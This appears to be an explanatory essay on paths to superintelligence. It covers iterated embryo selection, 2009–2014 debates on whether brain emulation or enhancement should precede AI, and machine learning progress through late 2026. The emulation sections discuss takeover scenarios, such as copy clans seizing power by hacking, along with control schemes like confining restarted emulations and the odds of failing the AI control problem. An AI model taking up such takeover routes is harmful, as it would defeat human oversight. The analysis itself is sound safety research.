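Making sperm and eggs from stem cells would remove the shortage of embryos, because a few donated cells could supply an almost unlimited number of eggs. A couple could then choose from a hundred embryos and gain up to 19 IQ points. Returns diminish after that, and choosing from a thousand would add only about five more points. Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger gains from iterated embryo selection, which would use the same technology to make sperm and eggs from the chosen embryos, combine them into new embryos, and select again. They thought the sperm and eggs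 for each round could mature within six months or less. The scores in each new batch would centre on the average of the chosen parents and vary around it because the parents' genes are reshuffled.

Repeated selection works better than a single large selection because each round starts from a higher average, so a moderately good result is enough each time. Selecting only once would require finding an extremely rare embryo in a huge batch. At six months a round, ten rounds would take about five years.

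Shulman and Bostrom estimated that keeping the top tenth of each batch would add less than 65 IQ points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. Both limits equal 13 points a round, about what the formula gives for the average of the top tenth of a very large batch. The real gain would be smaller because the favourable variants become common after a few rounds, leaving less variation to select from. Shulman and Bostrom put the maximum gain, with every common variant set to its better version, at between 100 and 300 points.

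Bostrom thought that people conceived in this way might on average match or somewhat exceed the most intelligent person who has ever lived. His estimate extrapolates far beyond the data behind polygenic scores, which come from people within the normal range. Nobody knows whether the genetic effects would still add up in the same way so far outside that range. Gwern also lists the unknown effects of such extreme scores among the method's drawbacks.

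Shulman and Bostrom warned that the method would also cause inbreeding if a project repeatedly crossed cells within a small group. To avoid this, the project would need many donors at the start or would have to use some of its selection to remove harmful recessive genes. Either approach would make the children less closely related to the parents who raised them. Gwern notes that a final cross with the parents' own cells would restore some resemblance but undo most of the gain. However, a project would need to do the selection only once. It could then use the resulting cell lines to produce many embryos and share the expense among many families.

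Repeated breeding in the laboratory depended on making human sperm and eggs from stem cells. Scientists had already produced fertile mice this way, but human cells had yielded only cells that resembled sperm and eggs. Scientists also had to avoid errors in the chemical marks that control which genes are active. In 2008 the Hinxton Group, an international body on stem cell ethics, predicted that usable human sperm and eggs would arrive within ten years. Katsuhiko Hayashi, an expert whom Bostrom quoted in the book, thought human use might be "10 or even 50 years" away. Sparrow (2013), in *In vitro eugenics*, described a similar cycle and thought the necessary sperm and eggs might be possible in the "not-too-distant future".

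None of these estimates was based on a trend, unlike the forecasts for emulation hardware. The cost of reading DNA was falling rapidly, but Gwern points out that stem cell research has no comparable trend. Human cloning once seemed imminent too, and Gwern notes that a method can work in the laboratory for years without reaching the clinic.

### When the effects would arrive

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone might have significant effects over the next fifty years, but probably not drastic ones. Larger effects could build up over several generations, and sperm and eggs made from stem cells could allow very large changes.

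The effect of a given gain on society depends on how many parents use the method. Bostrom's book includes a table of scenarios from the joint work. If 0.25% of parents chose the best of ten embryos, the effect would be negligible for a generation. If 10% did, a large fraction of Harvard undergraduates would have been selected as embryos. If more than 90% did, education and incomes would rise substantially.

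A modest gain in average IQ has its largest effect at the extremes. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 11.5 points, about 1 in 78 would.

Bostrom allowed five to ten years to collect enough genetic data for reasonably effective selection, another ten for many parents to take it up, and twenty to twenty-five more for the children to become productive adults. Counting from 2014, the last stage would end between 2049 and 2059, so he thought genetic enhancement was unlikely to affect society much before mid-century.

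The timetable depended on parents being willing to select embryos. In a 2004 poll, only 28% of Americans approved of doing so for strength or intelligence, compared with 68% for avoiding a fatal childhood disease. Bostrom thought attitudes could change within a decade once people saw that the method worked, as they had with IVF. The share of Americans who said they would use IVF to treat infertility rose from 18% a few years before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 to 53% shortly after the birth.

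Safety testing would probably not delay simple embryo selection by much. New medical techniques usually take at least a decade to get from a successful experiment to the clinic, but choosing among ordinary IVF embryos involves no new operation on them. Testing would be harder to avoid for iterated selection. Hayashi suggested in 2013 that developing usable sperm and eggs could take 10 to 50 years. If so, and if the rounds of selection took another five years, the first children would reach adulthood between about 2048 and 2088, not counting any extra trials.

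Gene therapy for adults would in theory avoid the wait for a generation to grow up, but doctors would have to insert the new genes into a very large number of brain cells. Bostrom also expected the benefits to be smaller because the brain would already have developed. He thought both gene therapy and drugs were harder to perfect than selection and less likely to have dramatic effects.

By these estimates, the first large group of enhanced adults would start work around the 2050s. Most of the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave machine intelligence at least an even chance of arriving by 2050. Anyone counting on enhanced people to solve the alignment problem in time therefore had to hope that machine intelligence would arrive later than that, or that enhancement could go faster.

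## 2009 to 2014: why many wanted emulation or enhancement to come first

Some of the researchers who forecast these routes also argued about which should come first. Salamon, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the "vast majority" of participants saw emulation as the safer route to AGI, but gives no count. The workshop took place at the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. It probably attracted people who already worried about AI and took emulation seriously, so the poll does not show what AI researchers or neuroscientists in general thought.

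A preference about the order is useful only if someone can influence it. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that funding can change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He thought these would matter even if every possible technology will eventually be built, which is the reason scientists often give for saying that nobody can influence the order. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that add to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), and speeding up those that reduce it.

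### Emulation as a platform for building AI

Salamon and Shulman saw emulation as a step toward AI, and thought emulated people might be better placed than biological ones to build it safely. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on their joint work, Salamon pointed out that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster.

Emulated minds could also change. Their owners could try variations on a brain and immediately copy the successful ones to every available computer. They could save a worker at peak productivity and restart from that copy whenever the worker's mood or goals shifted. A clan of copies of one person might take power by economic means or by hacking. Salamon expected a world of emulations, like the present world, to end in one of four lasting states: totalitarianism, extinction, an intelligence explosion (a rapid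 rise in ability as machines improve their own design) that people control, or one that they do not. She thought passing through emulation probably improved the odds of a good ending.

Many wanted emulation to come first partly because people already understand other people fairly well. Before the technology existed, a project could decide whom to scan and could design institutions that reward emulations for behaving as intended. Nobody could prepare this way for an AI of unknown design. Preparation matters most in a race, when developers are tempted to drop safety measures to save time.

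In the talk, Salamon described an extreme version of this idea. A project could repeatedly start the same person from the same saved state, test how they behave, and then confine them to roles in which they are predictable. She compared this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch every inmate, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it.

Human supervisors would also struggle to follow an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than they do, but many copies of an emulation running on fast computers might keep up.

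Fast emulations would also do more thinking for each unit of computing power they used. If an emulated researcher thought 1,000 times faster than a person, a one-day computer experiment would take almost three years of the researcher's time, so the researcher would have good reason to think hard about the design first. Salamon and Shulman expected this to favour deep theory over brute computing force. Yudkowsky had joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Salamon argued that this IQ would stop falling for emulations, because they would speed up along with their computers.

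The largest benefit would go to a project that was ahead of its rivals:

research time gained = lead × speed-up

Salamon put the American lead in developing the atomic bomb at four years. If a project had the same lead in emulation, and its emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

This works only while the careful project is the only one with emulations, because once its rivals have them, their AI designers think 1,000 times faster too. It also requires plenty of spare computing power. If hardware was the last requirement to be met, as Sandberg's 2014 model suggested it might be, a project could at first barely run one emulation at ordinary speed.

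### Whether emulations would be safer in themselves

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examined three reasons for thinking that emulation would be safer than AI, and found grounds to doubt each.

One argument for developing emulation first was that people would better understand what emulations can do. Bostrom found this plausible, since people have long experience with human minds and had none with human-level AI. But that experience is with unaltered minds, so it is a poor guide to how a mind would respond to changes meant to make it more capable. Careful programmers, by contrast, might design an AI whose workings and development they could understand. Bostrom concluded that an emulation might be more predictable than a typical AI at the same stage, but not clearly more predictable than one built by competent programmers who cared about safety. The strength of his objection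 therefore depends on how likely AI was to be designed this carefully.

Another reason was that emulations would inherit human motives. Bostrom replied that this might require a very accurate copy. The copy might even have to be more accurate than an emulation needs to be to make money, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary from the online reading group on his book. In that case a company could have a profitable emulation before it had a trustworthy one. Bostrom expected the first emulations to be crude, so they might not keep the original person's motives.

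Even a perfect copy would not necessarily be safe. People can be selfish and cruel, and even someone chosen for exceptional virtue might behave differently with superhuman abilities, in alien surroundings, and with a chance to take over the world. Bostrom was left with the weaker claim that an emulation would be more likely to have roughly human goals and less likely to care only about making paperclips. How reassuring this was, he thought, depended on one's view of human nature.

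The last reason was that emulation would bring a slower takeoff, the rise from human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. Bostrom saw no clear case for this, though he could think of possible explanations. Emulations use computing power less efficiently than AI could, so there might be less unused capacity available when they arrived. They might also surpass people only in speed and number, while an AI could combine all the available computers into one greater intellect. But *Superintelligence 27* notes that emulation could also advance abruptly. A slow takeoff would give people more time to correct mistakes, but it would also make it more likely that several rival powers emerged together, and Bostrom doubted that this would be good.

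None of these objections implies that emulation is as dangerous as AI. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), simulated brains need only be safer than the alternatives to be an improvement. Bostrom's other two objections are more serious because they apply even if emulations are safer than AI.

### Getting brain-inspired AI instead

An attempt at emulation might succeed only in part and produce neuromorphic AI instead. Bostrom called this a technology coupling, where developing one technology tends to lead to another. AI research had already borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour. Neural networks were inspired by the brain, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, drew on behaviourist psychology.

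Bostrom thought that neuromorphic AI would, on average, be less safe than "synthetic" AI, which programmers design without copying the brain. Programmers usually have to understand how something will work to build it from the ground up, while people who assemble pieces copied from biology may not need to. People who emulate a brain may not need to understand it either, but a good emulation would have human motives, which a neuromorphic AI would not have by default.

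A push for the best outcome could therefore produce the worst. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a good outcome is 60% with emulation, 40% with synthetic AI and 20% with neuromorphic AI, and that synthetic AI would come first if nobody interfered. If a push for emulation succeeds with probability p and otherwise yields neuromorphic AI, it improves the odds only when

0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.4

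which means that p must be greater than one half.

People disagreed about how likely the spillover was, and Salamon was least certain about this part of the plan. Progress in hardware, brain imaging or computational neuroscience would speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation. She thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that more funding could help there. But a better account of how neural circuits compute is also what AI programmers would most want to use.

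Sandberg was less worried. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, he and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation research findings might not help AI very much. The later essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes the opposite view, and calls anything between 5% and 95% of a solution quite bad.

### A second transition

Even if a push did produce safe emulations, someone could still build AI afterwards. Bostrom expected mature AI to be the more powerful technology. It would make emulations obsolete, except as a way to preserve individual people, but not the reverse. By the same reasoning, he preferred superintelligence to come before nanotechnology. A superintelligence could reduce the risks from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not do the same for superintelligence, so a world that developed nanotechnology first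 would have to face both sets of risks.

Let e be the chance of catastrophe in the transition to emulation, and a the chance of catastrophe when AI arrives in a world that already has emulations. The total risk with emulation first is

e + (1 − e) × a

The factor 1 − e is the chance that the world survives the transition to emulation and so has to face AI as well.

Suppose that AI would carry a 40% risk if it came first, and that the transition to emulation would carry a 15% risk. Starting with emulation is then safer only if it lowers the later risk from AI to less than 29%. If AI carried an 80% risk when it came first, lowering that to 76% would be enough. If it carried only a 10% risk, starting with emulation could not be safer, because the transition to emulation alone would be riskier than AI. Bostrom therefore thought that the emulation-first path should attract only people who were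 quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI.

Bostrom did expect emulations to lower the later risk from AI. They would be less outmatched by an AI than biological people would, although the gap could still be wide. In his version of the lead-time argument, a project with a six-month lead and emulations running 100,000 times faster than people would gain 50,000 years of emulation time, provided that the first emulations were cooperative, patient and concerned about safety. Salamon and Shulman's plan had assumed from the start that AI would follow emulation. But Bostrom thought it very unclear whether the reduction in the later risk would outweigh the added risk of the transition to emulation.

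### When promoting emulation made sense

Bostrom concluded that promoting emulation was most attractive to someone who

- was very pessimistic about people solving the control problem for AI,
- was not too worried about neuromorphic AI, a world of rival powers or a second transition,
- thought that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, and
- wanted superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

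The condition about timing is there because a push could change which technology came first only if both were likely to arrive at around the same time. If AI was going to arrive decades before emulation, no realistic amount of funding would reverse the order, and if emulation was well ahead, it would come first without a push.

The preference for a middling date follows from Bostrom's confidence that emulation was at least fifteen years away, because faster work on it could not make a difference if machine intelligence came sooner. And someone who wanted as much time as possible to prepare would not want to hurry any route.

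Pessimism about AI did not always lead people to favor speeding up emulation. At another workshop, which the Singularity Institute held after its 2011 summit, participants put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if AI came first. Their best guess was still that humanity should not speed up emulation technology, because they thought doing so would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner. They believed an earlier arrival would probably make a good outcome less likely.

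Bostrom's conditions also assume that future generations count as much as people alive today. A superintelligence that turned out well could probably save people now living, almost all of whom would otherwise die within a century. Bostrom accepted that anyone who cares mainly about existing people therefore has more reason to want both emulation and AI quickly.

### Emulation and computer security

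Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the danger of emulation depends largely on computer security. An emulation can run on any sufficiently powerful computer. If owners can keep control of their computers, anyone who wants to run more emulations has to pay for the processing time, and emulation looks comparatively safe. If processing time is easy to steal, the most skilful thieves can run the most copies, which Eckersley and Sandberg thought would make emulation more likely to destabilise relations between states.

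Eckersley and Sandberg thought that openness about research methods and software would make emulation safer if people could secure the computers running it, but might make it more dangerous if they could not. They saw some reason to expect that such security was achievable, and tentatively recommended open research and open-source software.

They also argued that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This is hard to combine with Salamon and Shulman's plan, because computers fast enough to give a careful project its thousands of years of research would give society very little warning or time to adjust to emulations.

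Eckersley and Sandberg suggested, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them might be safer, because there would be more emulations at the start. Scanning first would also leave AI programmers with less theory to borrow, which would weaken the objection about neuromorphic AI.

### Smarter people first

Biological enhancement seemed to offer some of the same benefits without creating a new kind of mind. In The Conversation, Bostrom described enhancing human thinking first, through genetic engineering and better institutions, as "perhaps the most attractive path" to superintelligence. He expected enhanced people to make faster progress in computer science and so bring superintelligence sooner, though he did not think they could keep up with machines themselves. On balance, he thought an earlier arrival was better if more competent people oversaw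 it.

The earlier date would not necessarily be harmful. If enhancement sped up all intellectual work equally, people would do just as much work on the control problem before AI arrived, only in fewer years. Bostrom acknowledged that having fewer years would be bad if solving the problem took long experience, as learning to avoid war might take generations. But nobody can gain direct experience of an intelligence explosion until it is too late, so he thought solving the control problem depended mostly on foresight and theory.

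He also expected enhancement to help more with the control problem than with building AI. AI researchers can learn much by trial and error, so time can partly make up for a lack of brilliance. Control researchers have fewer experiments to learn from, and people also need foresight to recognise that the problem deserves attention.

MIRI was less sure that enhancement would help. Its *New Paper*, an October 2013 announcement of Shulman and Bostrom's study of embryo selection, describes iterated embryo selection as possibly the only method besides emulation that could raise intelligence enough to substantially shift the odds of getting Friendly AI before some other AGI. A much smarter humanity might be wiser and more likely to succeed. But AGI research was "more parallelizable" than Friendly AI research, meaning that it was easier to divide among many people, so enhancement might speed up AGI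 more than the work of making it safe.

Suppose, for example, that building AGI takes 10,000 person-years of work that researchers can divide freely. Making it safe takes 20 insights, each of which takes a year and builds on the one before. With 500 people working on AGI, both jobs take 20 years. If enhancement doubles the number of able researchers, AGI takes 10 years and safety still takes 20. If enhancement instead lets the best theorists reach each insight in three months, without adding researchers, safety takes 5 years and AGI still takes 20.

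Widespread embryo selection would supply both the extra researchers MIRI worried about and the better insights Bostrom hoped for. Reserving the method for future safety researchers would favour safety, but parents would have to choose the embryos some twenty years before the children chose their careers. Higher intelligence also does not guarantee better judgement about risk.

Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that working on the problem now would suit some of his generation's best mathematicians, however much time remained. He did not suggest waiting for enhanced people to take it over.

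## 2012 to 2026: how machine learning advanced

In 2012, two years before Bostrom's book compared the routes, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest with a neural network. The ideas behind the network were decades old, but the very large set of examples and the computing power to learn from them were new. Much of the later progress in machine learning came from finding ways to use more data and computing power.

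### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs that people sorted into categories. In its yearly contest, which used 1,000 of the categories, a program had to name the main object in photographs that were not in its training data. The program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

In *ImageNet classification with deep convolutional neural networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described a network with 60 million parameters and 650,000 artificial neurons, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The first five of its eight layers were convolutional, which means each applied the same small grids of parameters to every patch of the picture. A grid that responds to a vertical edge in one corner will respond to one anywhere, so the network does not have to learn to recognise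 edges separately at each position. The last three layers combined the results into a probability for each category.

Training a network this size takes an enormous number of multiplications, but most of them do not depend on one another. Graphics processors, originally built for video games, can do thousands of them at once. The Toronto team trained its network on two ordinary gaming cards in five to six days.

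The winning entries in 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 the Toronto entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, got 15.3%, and the runner-up got 26.2%.

The margin was large enough to attract attention, but the method mattered more. The Toronto network learned its features from the raw pixels, whereas the runner-up used features that experts had designed, such as summaries of local edges and textures, and learned from examples only in its last stage. Krizhevsky and colleagues also reported that larger networks and longer training had kept improving their results, and they expected faster processors and bigger data sets to improve them further. Researchers could therefore make progress without first working out how vision works. In this case, much of what had been missing was scale, rather than the kind of insight that Bostrom had thought AI might need.

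This recipe still had an expensive part, because somebody had to label every photograph.

### Predicting the next word

Text removes the need for labels. A language model takes a passage and gives a probability for every word that might come next, and the word that really does come next is the correct answer. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gave the correct token probability p, its error, or loss, on that token is

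loss = −ln p

Suppose the passage is "The capital of Peru is". A model that gives "Lima" a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over all the tokens in the training text, just as it lowered the error on the rents of the three flats. A 100,000-word book provides more than 100,000 such predictions to train on, and people had already put a vast amount of text on the internet for other reasons.

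A single training objective, predicting the next token, could serve many tasks because text contains examples of so many. Being able to add helps a model predict the end of a worked sum. Being able to translate helps it predict the English half of a bilingual document, and being able to partly work out what a program does helps it predict the next line of code. Developers don't have to list these abilities in advance or build a separate system for each. A user can set the model a task by writing a passage whose natural continuation is the answer. The model produces a token, adds it to the passage, and repeats. In 2020, OpenAI showed that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, could perform many tasks when given a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters.

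A likely continuation of a text is not always a helpful one, since a question on a web page may be followed by more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore also trained models to follow human preferences.

Most large language models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Earlier language models usually processed a passage one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. Information from early words tended to fade from the summary, and a graphics processor spent much of its capacity idle because each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer instead connects each token directly to all the earlier ones:

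1. Turn each token into a list of numbers, called a vector.
2. From each vector, calculate three more, called the query, the key and the value.
3. Compare a token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens. Each comparison gives a score, which is high when the two vectors match well.
4. Convert the scores into weights that add up to 1, and use them to take a weighted average of the value vectors. Add the result to the token's own vector.
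5. Pass the new vector through a small neural network, then repeat steps 2 to 5 in the next layer. After the last layer, convert the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Steps 2 to 4 are called attention. In the sentence "The vase was fragile, so Ana wrapped it", suppose the query for "it" scores 3 with "vase", 1 with "Ana" and 0 with "wrapped", ignoring the other words. The transformer turns each score s into a weight by calculating e^s and dividing it by the total for all three words. The weights are about 84% for "vase", 11% for "Ana" and 4% for "wrapped", so the vector for "it" now mostly carries information about the vase. The numbers that produce queries, keys and values are parameters, so the model learns from the training text which words are relevant to which others.

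The main benefit for training is speed. The whole passage is known in advance, so the computer can work on all the positions at once, as long as no position uses tokens that come after it. A passage of 1,000 tokens yields about 1,000 predictions in one pass, and almost all of the work is arithmetic that suits graphics processors. Developers now had a design that could use far more computing power, and they had enough data to match. They still needed to know how much they would gain from a bigger model and how big to make it.

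### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models falls smoothly as their size, data and computing power increase. They advised developers with growing budgets to increase model size much faster than the amount of training text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* recounts that this advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

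Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where they trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss per token.
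- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A and α are constants that the researchers fit to the results.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited data, and B and β are also fitted constants.

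Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data.

DeepMind's own models make a good example. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, which the team built to test the new law, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, at about the same cost in computing power. The constants depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a fit for C4, a large collection of web pages, with E = 1.8691, A = 520.8, B = 1,487.7 and α = β = 0.35266. With those constants the formula gives

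Gopher: 1.8691 + 0.0478 + 0.1334 = 2.0503

Chinchilla: 1.8691 + 0.0780 + 0.0775 = 2.0246

Under the formula, no model can get below a loss of 1.8691, so the models are best compared by how far they exceed it, which is 0.1812 for Gopher and 0.1555 for Chinchilla. Nearly three quarters of Gopher's excess comes from the data term, which means the model was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. By the same formula, a model with 46 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens would match Gopher's loss with about half the computing power. In practice, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on most tests, including a broad exam of school and professional subjects on which it scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%.

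The best split between size and data follows from the same constants. When α and β are equal, multiplying the two extra terms together gives a number that depends only on N × D, and so only on the budget. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting A/N^α equal to B/D^α gives

D/N = (B/A)^(1/α) ≈ 19.6

This is close to the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter that developers took from the Chinchilla work. GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, and by a factor of 4 for the largest models of 2022.

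### Predicting a run before paying for it

Developers can also use a scaling law to budget for a large model. They train a set of small models, fit the constants, and put the planned model's size and data into the formula to predict its loss. On the C4 constants, ten times Chinchilla's computing power would be enough to train a model with about 220 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens. The excess loss would fall by a third, from 0.155 to 0.104. Every further factor of ten removes another third of what remains, and halving the excess takes about fifty times the computing power. Returns diminish steeply, but a company can calculate them before it commits the money. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4, then its largest model, from models that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computing power.

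The forecast covers the model's loss, not its abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses abilities that emerge only in larger models, tasks on which larger models do worse, and models that suddenly begin to generalise late in training. A developer in 2020 could forecast that a larger model would predict text better, but had to build it to find out whether it could write a working program.

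The best split also depends on what the developer wants to minimise. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that expects millions of users also has to pay to run the model for every answer. Many developers therefore train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests, accepting a higher training cost to make each answer cheaper.

Other researchers have since corrected the original work. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split between model size and data by three methods, and the third, a fitted formula, disagreed with the other two. For Gopher's compute budget, the formula gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, while one of the other methods, applied to C4 text, gave 73 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found that the fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values and that the published constants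 were rounded too heavily. A corrected fit agreed with the rule of increasing size and data in equal proportion, so the example above uses later constants.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had gone wrong because of its schedule for shrinking the gradient descent steps during training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) tested this and found that the schedule made little difference. A larger problem was that the warm-up, an opening phase of very small steps, had been too long for the small models. They needed extra text to make up for it, and so seemed to need more data per parameter than large models did. Kaplan's team had also left the last layer out of its count of the computation used, and had not tuned the training settings separately for each model size.

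These errors had little effect on the practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined three ways of counting the parameters in Hoffmann's models, which differed by up to 15.2%, and found that the choice barely changed the recommended ratio. Predictions are less reliable far outside the fitted range, where developers most need them. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised formula that, on one large set of training runs, roughly halved the error for models within the range of the data. For models far beyond that range, its error was almost as large as the old formula's.

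### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Next-word prediction trains a model to produce what people would probably have written, including their mistakes. People rarely write down all the false starts behind a solution, so the internet holds many more finished answers than records of how someone found them. From 2024, developers put much more effort into a form of reinforcement learning (training through rewards) in which the model attempts problems and a program checks the results.

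One common version works as follows:

1. Choose a problem with an answer that a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass a set of tests.
2. Have the model write several attempts, each with its working.
3. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 if it fails.
4. Subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward. Then adjust the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive result become more likely and those in the others become less likely.

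If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Whatever the successful attempts did differently, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach, becomes a little more common the next time.

If all eight attempts fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which helps explain why it became so productive only after years of training on text. The model also generates its own training material, and people supply only the problems and a way to check the answers. ImageNet, by contrast, needed people to label the pictures, and language models needed text that people had written.

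OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model of this kind, in September 2024. It wrote out its reasoning at length before answering, and it did better when it had more computing power for that reasoning. Such systems became known as reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method for training one in January 2025. It started with a model trained on text, applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and raised the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%.

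Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, examined the pace of improvement on four measures of AI capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them at about the time the reasoning models appeared. The timing does not prove that these models caused the acceleration, and Epoch AI cautions that the measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The speed-up may have been smaller in other areas. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, raises the same doubt. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

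### Capability in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

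GPT-3 (2020) had a horizon of about 9 seconds, and GPT-4 (2023) had one of about 4 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the coding and optimisation tasks.

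METR needed the new tasks because it could no longer distinguish the best models using the old ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, before that result, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after joining METR, she thought this was much too low. The November figure is close to her January forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so it does not show which view was more accurate.

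The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate of a horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiplications of the horizon may also not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks which take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

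A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any 27-hour job. METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people in the comparison are as new to the problem as a freshly hired contractor would be. In METR's earlier work, models did worse when tasks were messier or when people judged the whole result. The November tests included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful.

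The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. It gives AI systems real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as the human professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system managed 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model that the AI company released in November 2026, gives these scores:

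| Model | Developer | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 17.9% |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and more than doubled between one version of Fable and the next. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly three in five projects. The scores are lower than those for self-contained coding tasks, perhaps partly because a freelance project needs a client's approval, which is harder to turn into a training signal than a pass-or-fail test.

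Mathematics is at the other extreme, because a computer can check every line of a proof written in a language such as Lean. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Anthropic described an attempt in which its model Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a new result about the zeta function. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude and which ran to 17 million lines of Lean.

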